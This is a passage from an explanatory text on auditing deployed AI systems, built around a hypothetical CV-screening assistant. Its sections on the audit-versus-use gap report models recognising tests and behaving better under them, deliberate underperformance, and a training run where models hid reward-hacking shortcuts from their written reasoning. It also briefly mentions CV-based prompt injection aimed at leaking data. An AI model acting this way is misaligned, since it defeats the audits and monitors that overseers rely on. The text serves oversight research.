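However, these networks failed in about 6% of cases. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters at that rate, but it is ten times the limit for leaks. An error of one percentage point is ten million times a limit of one in a billion. The comparisons therefore support RoMA as a measure of common failures but provide almost no evidence of its accuracy for rare ones.

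The score also leaves out mistakes on unaltered inputs, because gRoMA starts only from inputs that the network classifies correctly. The image classifier in the 2023 experiment got 6.3% of its test images wrong, and none of those errors lowered its robustness score. A braking system that failed to recognise 1 pedestrian in 20 in perfect weather could still have excellent robustness for the other 19. The authority would have to set a separate limit for such mistakes.

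### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians. The authority sets a limit of one failure per billion hours of operation. The developer divides the possible disturbances into glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, and gives each a share of the permitted risk according to how often it occurs. The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians and compares the resulting upper bound with the limit.

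Nobody has carried out these steps. The example includes no actual braking system, images or measured failure rate, though Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept. They list certification of a real system as future work.

The calculation would be impossible in practice. They propose using Hoeffding's inequality to work out the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result. For scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

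n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the margin of error and α is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Even if the network made no mistakes in the test, the margin could not exceed the limit, so t is 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl choose a confidence of 99%, which makes α 0.01. The developer would need 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, images. At a billion images per second, the test would take 73 years, not counting the roughly 1,000 changed copies of each image.

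The zero-failure bound at the same confidence requires 4.6 billion tests, 500 million times fewer than Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many because it must hold for averages anywhere between 0 and 1, and because its margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests. For the leak limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, it would require about 150 million tests, compared with 30,000 for the zero-failure bound. Levy and Perl warn that the inequality is very conservative and suggest exploring other bounds, but the numbers are so large that the choice of bound determines whether the scheme is usable at all.

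The units in the example also don't match, because the aviation limit is per hour of operation and gRoMA estimates the probability of failure per input. A camera that takes 30 images per second takes 108,000 per hour. If each image had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the system would fail about once in 9,300 hours. Meeting the hourly limit would require a failure probability of roughly 1 in 100 trillion per image.

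The real relationship is more complicated, because consecutive images are similar and the brakes may respond correctly to the next image after failing on one. The authority would have to specify whether its limit applies to an image, an encounter with a pedestrian or an hour of driving. The screening assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. A limit of 1 leak in 10,000 applications permits about one leak a year at an employer that receives 10,000 applications a year, but about 200 a year in total if the provider has 200 such customers.

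An authority could adopt the first stage of the scheme without the second. For a failure-rate limit of 1 in 10,000, it could require 30,000 tests without a failure on inputs drawn from the operating domain.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone inputs

Another way to learn from tests that contain no failures is to measure how likely the model was to fail on each query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers tried to predict how high those would be.

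Researchers sort the test queries by elicitation probability and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest probabilities often follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. In simplified form, if each of these probabilities is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks in size by the same factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold.

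Suppose the most leak-prone of 100 applications leaks with probability 10⁻⁶, and the most leak-prone of 1,000 leaks with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in applications, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 applications, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8 for 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. An auditor could make this forecast from 1,000 applications without having seen a leak.

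Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes and four models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

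Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's log probabilities. A smaller experiment measured whether full responses contained a key piece of the instructions. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

A forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten is too imprecise for deciding whether a system complies. If the forecast were half the permitted rate, the true rate could be five times the limit. The highest probability is also a different quantity from the failure rate in the leak claim, which is an average over all applications. Jones and colleagues separately forecast the chance of at least one failure in a given number of queries, but even with 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were typically wrong by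 a factor of about 20.

The method is more useful for planning. A provider can use it to see that a risk will probably appear as the number of customers grows, and an auditor can use it to choose which applications to examine more closely. But if the model's supplier doesn't provide log probabilities, the auditor has to run each application many times. With 100 runs each, most applications with a leak probability far below 1% would show no leaks.

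### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, the tester deliberately makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with an altered copy of the model that produces harmful responses more readily. For every harmful response from the copy, they calculate how probable the same text would have been from the original. The estimated failure rate is

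(1/k) × the sum of p(x) / q(x) over all harmful responses x

Here k is the total number of responses, p(x) is the original model's probability of producing the text and q(x) is the copy's. Suppose the original reveals someone's data in 1 of 10,000 responses to a certain application, and the copy does so in half of them. In the simplest case, every leaking text is 5,000 times as probable from the copy. Among 500 responses from the copy, about 250 contain a leak, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the auditor had taken 500 responses from the original instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no leak.

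Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary runs per query and found that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for similar accuracy. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Rewording a query could change the result enormously. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but one of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. The auditor therefore has to repeat the procedure for many queries.

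The correction is right on average only if the altered copy can produce every failure that the original can. If the original sometimes leaks phone numbers but the copy leaks only names, the estimate will leave out the phone number leaks. Angell and colleagues prevent this by mixing the copy's word probabilities with the original's, but a small sample may still miss very rare kinds of failure. The method also requires the model's weights, so only the supplier of the assistant's language model, or an auditor with white-box access, could use it.

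For still rarer events, the method can fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested versions of importance sampling that search for inputs that cause a particular output, using events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest events, these versions often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. An auditor can't apply the 3/n rule to that zero, because the tests weren't a random sample of normal use.

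Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of six steps has a 1 in 10 probability given the previous step, the chain has a probability of one in a million. The method returned fewer estimates of zero, but some of its estimates were far too low. A rival method tended to overestimate, which is the safer error in an audit. Parulekar and Liu used only very small models, with one to four layers, and describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

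Checking any such method takes a lot of computation. The paper's reference values came from more than four billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of almost 50%.

### Do the test inputs resemble real ones?

All of these methods, from the simple count to importance sampling, assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. If they don't, running more tests won't correct the estimate. Suppose the auditor gives every invented applicant a different name to make leaks easier to detect, but the assistant leaks only when two applicants share a name. The auditor could run a million tests and find no leaks. If 1% of real applications involve namesakes and the assistant leaks in 5% of those, the true leak rate is 5 in 10,000, five times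 the limit.

Drawing test files at random from past applications reduces this risk, as long as future applications are similar. The auditor can also test unusual groups separately and weight the results by how common each group is, but errors in those weights carry over into the result. For example, 300 clean tests on namesakes support the 1 in 10,000 limit if namesakes make up 1% of applications. If the true share is 5%, the same tests support a limit of only 1 in 2,000. Ray and Thakkar defer uncertainty about the input distribution to future work, and Jones and colleagues did not study changes between testing and use. The auditor can later check the assumed shares against records from actual use.

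### Searching for failures

Auditors often search for rare failures using inputs designed to cause them, as when security testers write manipulated CVs to trick the assistant into revealing data. Suppose they try 10,000 and 40 succeed. The 0.4% success rate isn't the assistant's failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers designed the CVs to succeed. Real applicants might send such a CV once in ten years, or every day. Even if none had succeeded, the auditor couldn't conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, because failures might occur with ordinary CVs that the testers never tried. Jones and colleagues make both points about automated searches, which can find failures too rare to matter and miss others by trying the wrong inputs.

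A bound calculated from a collection of harmful prompts applies only to similar prompts, not to everything users ask. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that no harmful responses to 520 prompts would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful responses. Importance sampling also starts with a search for failures, but the tester records how much more probable the search made each one and can therefore calculate a failure rate.

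A search is still the quickest way to find faults that the provider can repair, although the auditor has to restart the 30,000 random tests after a repair. Searching is also more informative than random testing when people might trigger a failure deliberately. A string of text that would appear by chance in one CV in a billion can cause leaks every day once someone posts it on a job-seekers' forum.

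## Checking whether behaviour under audit matches behaviour in use

Even 30,000 clean tests support the leak claim only if the assistant handles test applications the way it handles real ones. But the provider may give the auditor different answers from those its customers get, or the language model may detect the test and behave differently without any wrongdoing by the provider. An auditor can catch a dishonest provider by comparing the audit's results with what customers see. This comparison won't detect a model that reacts to the test files themselves, because it will react to them through any account.

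### When the provider answers the auditor differently

The best-known precedent comes from the car industry. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software in certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers discovered the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

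A software provider often knows when an audit is taking place. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators currently have to notify companies in advance. A provider could mislead the auditor by substituting a different model, but any other part of the product could also differ between the audit and normal use.

### The random-sampling theorem

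*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies how far an auditor can limit such manipulation by choosing questions cleverly. In the paper's scenario, the provider answers truthfully during the audit but may replace its model afterwards. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's questions, because the auditor could ask them again. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, such as a decision tree. The paper examines how much the replacement could change the property that the auditor measured.

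That property is demographic parity, which a system satisfies if it selects members of two groups at the same rate. If the assistant selects 20% of men and 15% of women, it misses parity by five percentage points. The answer depends on the model's capacity, which is how well models of its type can reproduce arbitrary sets of outputs. A simple formula has low capacity because its result for one applicant restricts its results for similar ones. A very large model can memorise individual cases, so its capacity is high.

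The theorem is that if the provider's type of model could fit any data at all, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling. Clever questions help only when one answer rules out others. If every combination of answers is possible, the result for one applicant reveals nothing about the next, and all that matters is how many people the auditor tests from each group:

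largest possible change = 2 − (share of men tested + share of women tested)

The 2 is the width of the full range of the difference, from −100 to +100 percentage points. Suppose 6,000 men and 4,000 women have applied, and the auditor tests a tenth of each group and finds that the assistant selects 20% of both. A replacement model could repeat those answers, select all the untested men and reject all the untested women. It would then select 92% of men and 2% of women, a difference of 90 points. It could also do the reverse, so the possible values span 180 points, or 1.8. Testing a different tenth wouldn't narrow this range. To reduce it to 10 points, the auditor would have to test 95% of each group.

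This is a worst case, since no employer would keep a tool that selected every man. Random samples still accurately measure the model that answered the audit. The theorem shows that they can't restrict how a sufficiently flexible replacement treats people outside the sample.

Real models can't fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues also tried 500 configurations of four common model types, from linear models to large collections of decision trees. They used data on the exam results of 395 students, reoffending by 6,172 defendants and the incomes of 22,268 people, and tested a random tenth of each dataset. On the student and income data, the largest possible change in parity rose with capacity from near zero to almost the maximum of 2. The effect was weaker on the reoffending data, where no configuration had a capacity above 0.2 on a scale that ends at 1.

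On the two larger datasets, the most accurate configurations had fairly low capacity and were easy to audit, so an honest provider might well end up using one of them. But in most cases, the hardest configuration to audit was within one percentage point of the best one's accuracy, so a provider would lose little accuracy by using it. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access. They did not test language models, but the theorem's assumption probably fits those better, because they have far more capacity than any model in the experiments.

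### Checking against answers the auditor already knows

If the provider lies during the audit itself, the auditor needs information that the provider doesn't control. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose using a private set of cases with known correct answers. A provider that changes its answers to appear fair will usually make some wrong, so the auditor checks whether the answers are fair and whether the error rate is plausible for an honest system.

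The auditor must keep the cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public benchmark offers no protection. The method also fails if the correct answers show no difference between the groups, because then the answers that look fair are also the ones the auditor expects.

In simulations with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Raising the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 reduced the difference that a provider could hide to zero in one of four settings, which involved recognising whether someone was smiling. In the other three, some of it remained. Smiles are easy to recognise, so good models all have similar error rates and a manipulated one stands out.

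Hiring is more like the harder settings. If honest screening tools disagree with recruiters on 10% to 20% of applicants, a provider whose tool disagrees on about 10% could change many answers before its disagreement rate looked unusual. The auditor can still use files that recruiters have already assessed, as long as the provider has not seen them, but a normal disagreement rate is only weak evidence of honesty.

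### Comparing two sources

A more direct check is to compare what the auditor receives with what ordinary users receive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) cites a case from the 2024 European elections, in which researchers found significant discrepancies between the data TikTok supplied through its official interface and what its public site showed. Nobody can detect such a discrepancy from the official data alone, although it may only be a software fault.

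The two sources rarely match exactly, even if the provider is honest. For example, the official interface might give an applicant's sex, while the public one contains only a CV. The paper's solution is to infer sex from first names, which worked for 94.2% of the people in the experiment. An honest provider would therefore produce about seven accidental mismatches in 127 comparisons. The auditor raises an alarm only if there are clearly more, here more than about 12. The expected error rate has to come from an independent source, such as a census, because a provider that could influence it could disguise manipulation as ordinary error.

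The researchers tested this on a simulated system that predicted people's incomes. Its selection rate for women was 24% of the rate for men, below the usual minimum of 80%. After the simulated provider changed 32% of the negative answers for women to positive, an auditor with one source concluded that the system complied. An auditor with two sources, who used 127 of 750 queries for comparisons, detected the manipulation 70% of the time. Making about 340 comparisons raised the detection rate to 100%, but left fewer queries for measuring fairness, which made the fairness estimate less precise. These figures come from a simple model with yes-or-no answers, and they assume that the second source is genuine.

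### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may be able to detect tests without anyone having intended it, because its training data includes a lot of writing about how people test AI systems. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.92 for people.

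Developers now discuss the problem in their system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reported that the model recognised many of the alignment tests as tests and generally behaved unusually well after saying so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness together with deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. The two are related because a model that recognises a test of dangerous knowledge might deliberately do worse on it.

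These findings are easy to overinterpret. A model that can identify tests when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks. Even if a model remarks on a test, it might have behaved just as well without noticing. A model can also notice a test without saying so, as Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

An auditor can estimate how much a model's recognition of tests might affect the measured violation rate. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 28 of 1,000 test runs, or 2.8%. In 100 of the 1,000 runs it remarks that this looks like a test, and it breaks the rule in only one of them. In the other 900 it breaks the rule 27 times, or 3%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, 3% is a better estimate than 2.8%, though only slightly different. Now suppose the model also recognised the test in half of those 900 runs without saying so, and broke the rule in 1% of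 that half. The remaining 450 runs then contain about 22 violations, so the rate in real use would be about 5%.

Even this calculation assumes that the runs are otherwise alike, and the tests that are easiest to recognise as tests may also be more or less likely to provoke misbehaviour for other reasons. Anthropic's researchers tried to isolate the effect of recognising a test in Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with it, and misbehaviour increased in some of the tests. That is better evidence than comparing transcripts, but an auditor needs white-box access to collect it.

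### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors want to read it. If the assistant's model writes that a nurse "may have young children" and then lowers her score, the auditor has found something important. It is much less clear what the auditor can conclude if the reasoning never mentions children.

Developers often penalise a model during training for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what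 its models write in their reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from the safety report. Features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in such mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

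If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, and the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80. Although the behaviour had become worse, an auditor who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have reported a modest improvement, and one who searched the text for words associated with cheating would have reported a large one.

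An admission in a model's written reasoning is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one supports a finding of compliance only weakly. It makes sense to ask the supplier whether training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote, but the supplier may not know, because such a penalty can be accidental, as it was in Google's run. Checking the behaviour directly is safer. In the nurse's case, the auditor can remove the clues about children from her CV and see whether the score changes.

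The value of written reasoning also differs between models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A model's design matters too. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

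### Unannounced tests through ordinary accounts

Testing the assistant as a customer is the equivalent of driving Volkswagen's cars on the road. The auditor could ask a few employers to submit test applications alongside real ones through their own accounts, without telling the provider when. If the results differ from those of the announced audit by more than run-to-run variation can explain, the provider has to account for the difference.

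Large differences are easy to find this way. Suppose the assistant wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants during the audit and 3% in ordinary use. With 1,000 qualified applicants' files through each channel, the auditor would expect 10 wrongful rejections in the audit and 30 in ordinary use, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. If the rate in ordinary use were 1.5%, the auditor would need about 7,700 files per channel for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, though fewer if the same files went through both.

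Private auditors may find that the provider's terms of use forbid such tests, and they depend on employers who are willing to help. Public authorities are in a stronger position because EU product law allows them to obtain samples under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act, as published in 2024, lets them use this power remotely. But employers configure the assistant differently, so the auditor has to compare accounts with the same criteria. The provider may also notice unusual activity, and the model may recognise files that look artificial, however they arrive.

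### Comparison with records of real use

Logged applications avoid that last problem, because they were real when the assistant processed them. The auditor can draw 1,000 from an employer's records, run them again during the audit and compare the new recommendations with the original ones. Suppose ten recommendations would normally change between two identical runs, about half in each direction. If 45 change, 40 of them from rejection to pass, the assistant is more lenient during the audit than it was before.

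The provider may have an innocent explanation for a difference between audit and use, such as an update that improved the product, so the auditor needs the dates of all changes. The records must also be complete, so if the provider keeps them, the auditor should compare them with the employer's files, since an employer will usually know whom it rejected. Privacy law limits who may see the applications and for how long. The records don't show which applicants were qualified, so recruiters still have to assess the applicants before the auditor can calculate an error rate.

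### Realistic test cases

When an auditor has to invent test cases, the cases should look as much like real ones as possible. For the screening assistant, this means starting from real CVs, changing the personal details and keeping the spelling mistakes, odd layouts and irrelevant hobbies. The auditor can check the test files by mixing them with real ones and asking several models to tell them apart. If the models do clearly better than chance, the test files need more work.

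If the models fail, that is encouraging but not conclusive, because the model under audit may notice clues that the others missed. Realism is much harder to achieve for an agent that works with email, databases and other people over several hours, since every part of the imitation has to be convincing. Some situations are too dangerous or rare to draw from real use, so a test of how a model responds to a request for help with a biological weapon, for example, will always be somewhat artificial.

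### Penalties for deceiving the auditor

Penalties can make deception unattractive even when auditors detect it only some of the time. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US allegations about its 2.0-litre diesel cars, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. The AI Act, as published in 2024, allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request. Breaching the requirements for high-risk systems carries a higher maximum fine of €15 million or 3%, so a provider that expects to fail an honest audit might decide that lying is worth the risk unless it expects to pay both fines.

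The rule also doesn't cover a private auditor hired by the provider or a customer. That auditor can put a similar penalty in the contract, along with a right to test unannounced. Without such tests, a penalty has little effect. Volkswagen's cars, for example, passed official inspections for years even though the law already prohibited what the company was doing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe audits rigorous enough to rule out significant deception by an AI company, but they think such audits are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

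Fines can't deter a model from behaving differently when it is tested, and a provider that doesn't know its model does this has deceived nobody. The law could still require providers to check for such differences and report what they find.

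## Keeping the result valid after the system changes

An audit result describes the system as it was when the auditor tested it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The auditor of the screening assistant therefore needs a way to notice later changes and decide which require a new test.

### How a result expires

The provider or its supplier may change part of the product, or an employer may connect it to another tool, such as one that checks references. The result can become invalid even if the product stays the same, because applicants change. If most of them start writing their CVs with the same chatbot, the assistant has to choose between CVs that look much more alike than those in the test.

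Some systems also keep learning while in use. Suppose the assistant retrains every month on records of whom the employer hired. If it starts by rejecting a few good nurses with foreign degrees, the employer hires fewer of them, and the next month's data contain even less evidence that such nurses do well. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk of these feedback loops as far as possible.

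### A reversal in two months

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured how chatbots treat users who show signs of delusional thinking. A simulated user talked to each model for 20 turns. The study counted harmful behaviours, such as flattery and escalation, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or recommending professional help. It compared GPT-5's results from October 2025 with those from an earlier test, SpiralBench, in August, using the 14 opening prompts the two tests shared. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse, although both tests used the API and the same model name.

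Different teams ran the two tests, so differences in method might explain part of the reversal. But GPT-4o, which both teams also tested, behaved about the same in both tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider can point that GPT-5 name at a new version, so a silent update is quite possible. The chatbot researchers overstate the problem when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a product can change the next day, since one of their two models hardly changed. GPT-5 also changed for the better, though an auditor would still have had to withdraw the August result.

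Asking for a dated version of a model helps, but the model may still change under the same version name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers consider a silent update the only plausible explanation. A software fault could also produce eight exact zeros, although the researchers had checked that the procedure and version name were the same. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model with a fixed version name, run at its low-effort setting, initially reasoned before answering in 59% of runs and later in none.

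Customers can rarely tell what has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine offered model names with dates or other version labels, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they receive is the one tested in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek released ten versions under one model name over 19 months. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that restrict or could discourage benchmarking.

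### What EU law requires after the sale

Article 72 of the AI Act, as published in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to set up a post-market monitoring system. They must actively collect and analyse data on each product's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies. The plan for this monitoring forms part of the technical documentation. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks they notice.

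Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a fault that made the screening assistant reject women because of their sex could qualify. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a probable link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for the most widespread cases. A low number of reports is poor evidence of safety, because a provider that monitors its product badly will find few incidents to report.

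Under the Act, the provider must also repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An employer who makes such a change, which could include starting to use the screening assistant to decide whom to dismiss, takes on the legal duties of a provider.

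It is much harder to say when an ordinary update "affects compliance". If a new language model raises the rate of wrong rejections from 0.4% to 0.8%, the assistant still meets its 1% limit but wrongly rejects twice as many qualified people. Abraham and Bucknall point out that such legal terms rarely come with behavioural thresholds. They suggest requiring a full re-evaluation after a large change in abilities or refusals, new documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a log entry after a change to a component, such as a filter. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and they acknowledge that providers could tune their products to whichever test triggers a review.

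### Approving changes in advance

A provider can avoid some repeat assessments by planning its changes. Under the AI Act, a change to a system that learns in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. US law has a more developed version of this idea for medical devices. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

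A 2019 FDA discussion paper, published before the law, described a hypothetical plan for a program that monitors intensive care patients. The program reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as it detects at least as many real emergencies as before. It also specifies in advance how the manufacturer will collect and label the data, and what results the new version must achieve. If the new version meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it without further review. But if the manufacturer finds that the program can now predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, it has to go back to the FDA, because doctors would use the device differently.

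The screening assistant's provider could write a similar plan for new versions of the language model. One condition might be that a version wrongly rejects at most 12 applicants in a test on 2,000 new files from qualified applicants. A version that wrongly rejects exactly 1% of qualified applicants would average 20 wrong rejections in such a test and have only about a 4% chance of passing. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, because if a provider tested ten such versions, each on new files, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one would pass.

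Employers can require an update to pass tests before they accept it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on a hosted model write down what it must do, such as return valid output in a set format, and test every update against these rules. It cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. But a customer can delay an update only if the supplier keeps the old version available.

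### Separating a real change from noise

A simple way to detect an update is to run a fixed set of applications again and count how many recommendations differ. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as

D = the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

Part of D is ordinary run-to-run variation, so the auditor has to compare D with the disagreement between two runs of the same version. In research that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites, that disagreement was 2.8% in one case and 7.0% in another. Differences beyond this variation may be improvements. D also doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a rejection that now comes with a false reason, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well.

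The auditor also needs new applications, because a fixed set alone would not reveal a change in the applicants, and a provider could eventually tune its product to that set. If results on the fixed set change, something in the system has changed. If they stay the same while the error rate on new applications rises, the applicants have probably changed.

The test itself has to stay the same. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), the scores chatbots gave jumped from one day to the next. The researchers had changed the order of the questions between the days, and they concluded that this was the most likely cause, because every model showed the jump and one day's news could hardly alter judgments of old events. Tracking several measures also makes sense. In the moral judgment study, one component of a model's bias halved while a related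 one stayed exactly the same, so a single summary figure could have hidden the change.

### Looking often without raising false alarms

Suppose recruiters supply 200 new files from qualified applicants every month, and the auditor raises an alarm if the assistant rejects five or more. If the true rate is exactly 1%, this happens by chance in about 5% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

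1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

The auditor would therefore have a 46% chance of accusing a compliant provider at least once. Raising the limit to seven rejections would reduce the yearly chance to about 5%, but the auditor would then ignore five rejections in each of three consecutive months, which together are strong evidence of a problem. The calculation also fails if the auditor starts checking every week. Ray and Thakkar note that two common formulas for margins of error, the Hoeffding and Wilson bounds, are valid only when the sample size is fixed in advance.

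Sequential methods remain valid however often the auditor looks at the results. In one of them, the auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets that the rate of wrong rejections is 3%, against the provider's claim of at most 1%. A wrong rejection is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so each one multiplies the money by 3. Each pass multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the provider's claim is true, the bet is fair at best. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that someone making such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The auditor therefore raises an alarm when the money reaches €20, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm across all looks to at most 5%.

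| Month | Wrong rejections in 200 files | The money is multiplied by | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 4.5 | €4.54 |
| February | 1 | 0.05 | €0.23 |
| March | 6 | 13.9 | €3.26 |
| April | 7 | 42.6 | €139 |

The monthly rule would have raised an alarm in January, perhaps because of bad luck. The bet reaches €20 only in April, after two bad months in a row.

This bet can be slow to detect a violation that starts after months of good results. After six months with two rejections each, the auditor would have less than a hundredth of a cent left. If an update then tripled the error rate and the assistant rejected six applicants a month, the alarm would come only in the sixth month after the update. If the auditor instead divides the €1 into twelve parts and starts a new bet with one part each month, the alarm would come in the second. The total still has at most a 5% chance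 of reaching €20 by mistake during the year. A bet on 3% also tends to lose money if the true rate is below about 1.8%, so it could miss a rate of 1.5%. Spreading the stake over several rates helps, but small violations will always take longer to detect.

To establish that the assistant complies, the auditor needs a confidence sequence like the one in Ray and Thakkar's tool, because the absence of an alarm isn't enough. A confidence sequence is a running margin of error that holds for all of the auditor's checks at once.

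### Auditing as estimating a risk

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes basing all audits of systems in use on this kind of reasoning. It treats a legal requirement as a constraint and the audit as a continuing estimate of the risk that the system violates that constraint. When the risk exceeds an acceptable level, someone intervenes, and the findings guide the next update.

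For the screening assistant, the constraint is the 1% limit on wrong rejections. If the running estimate is between 0.6% and 1.8%, the auditor can't exclude a violation and should ask for more files. If the range moves to between 1.3% and 3%, the provider should withdraw the latest update. With only a single verdict from last March, the auditor couldn't have told these two situations apart.

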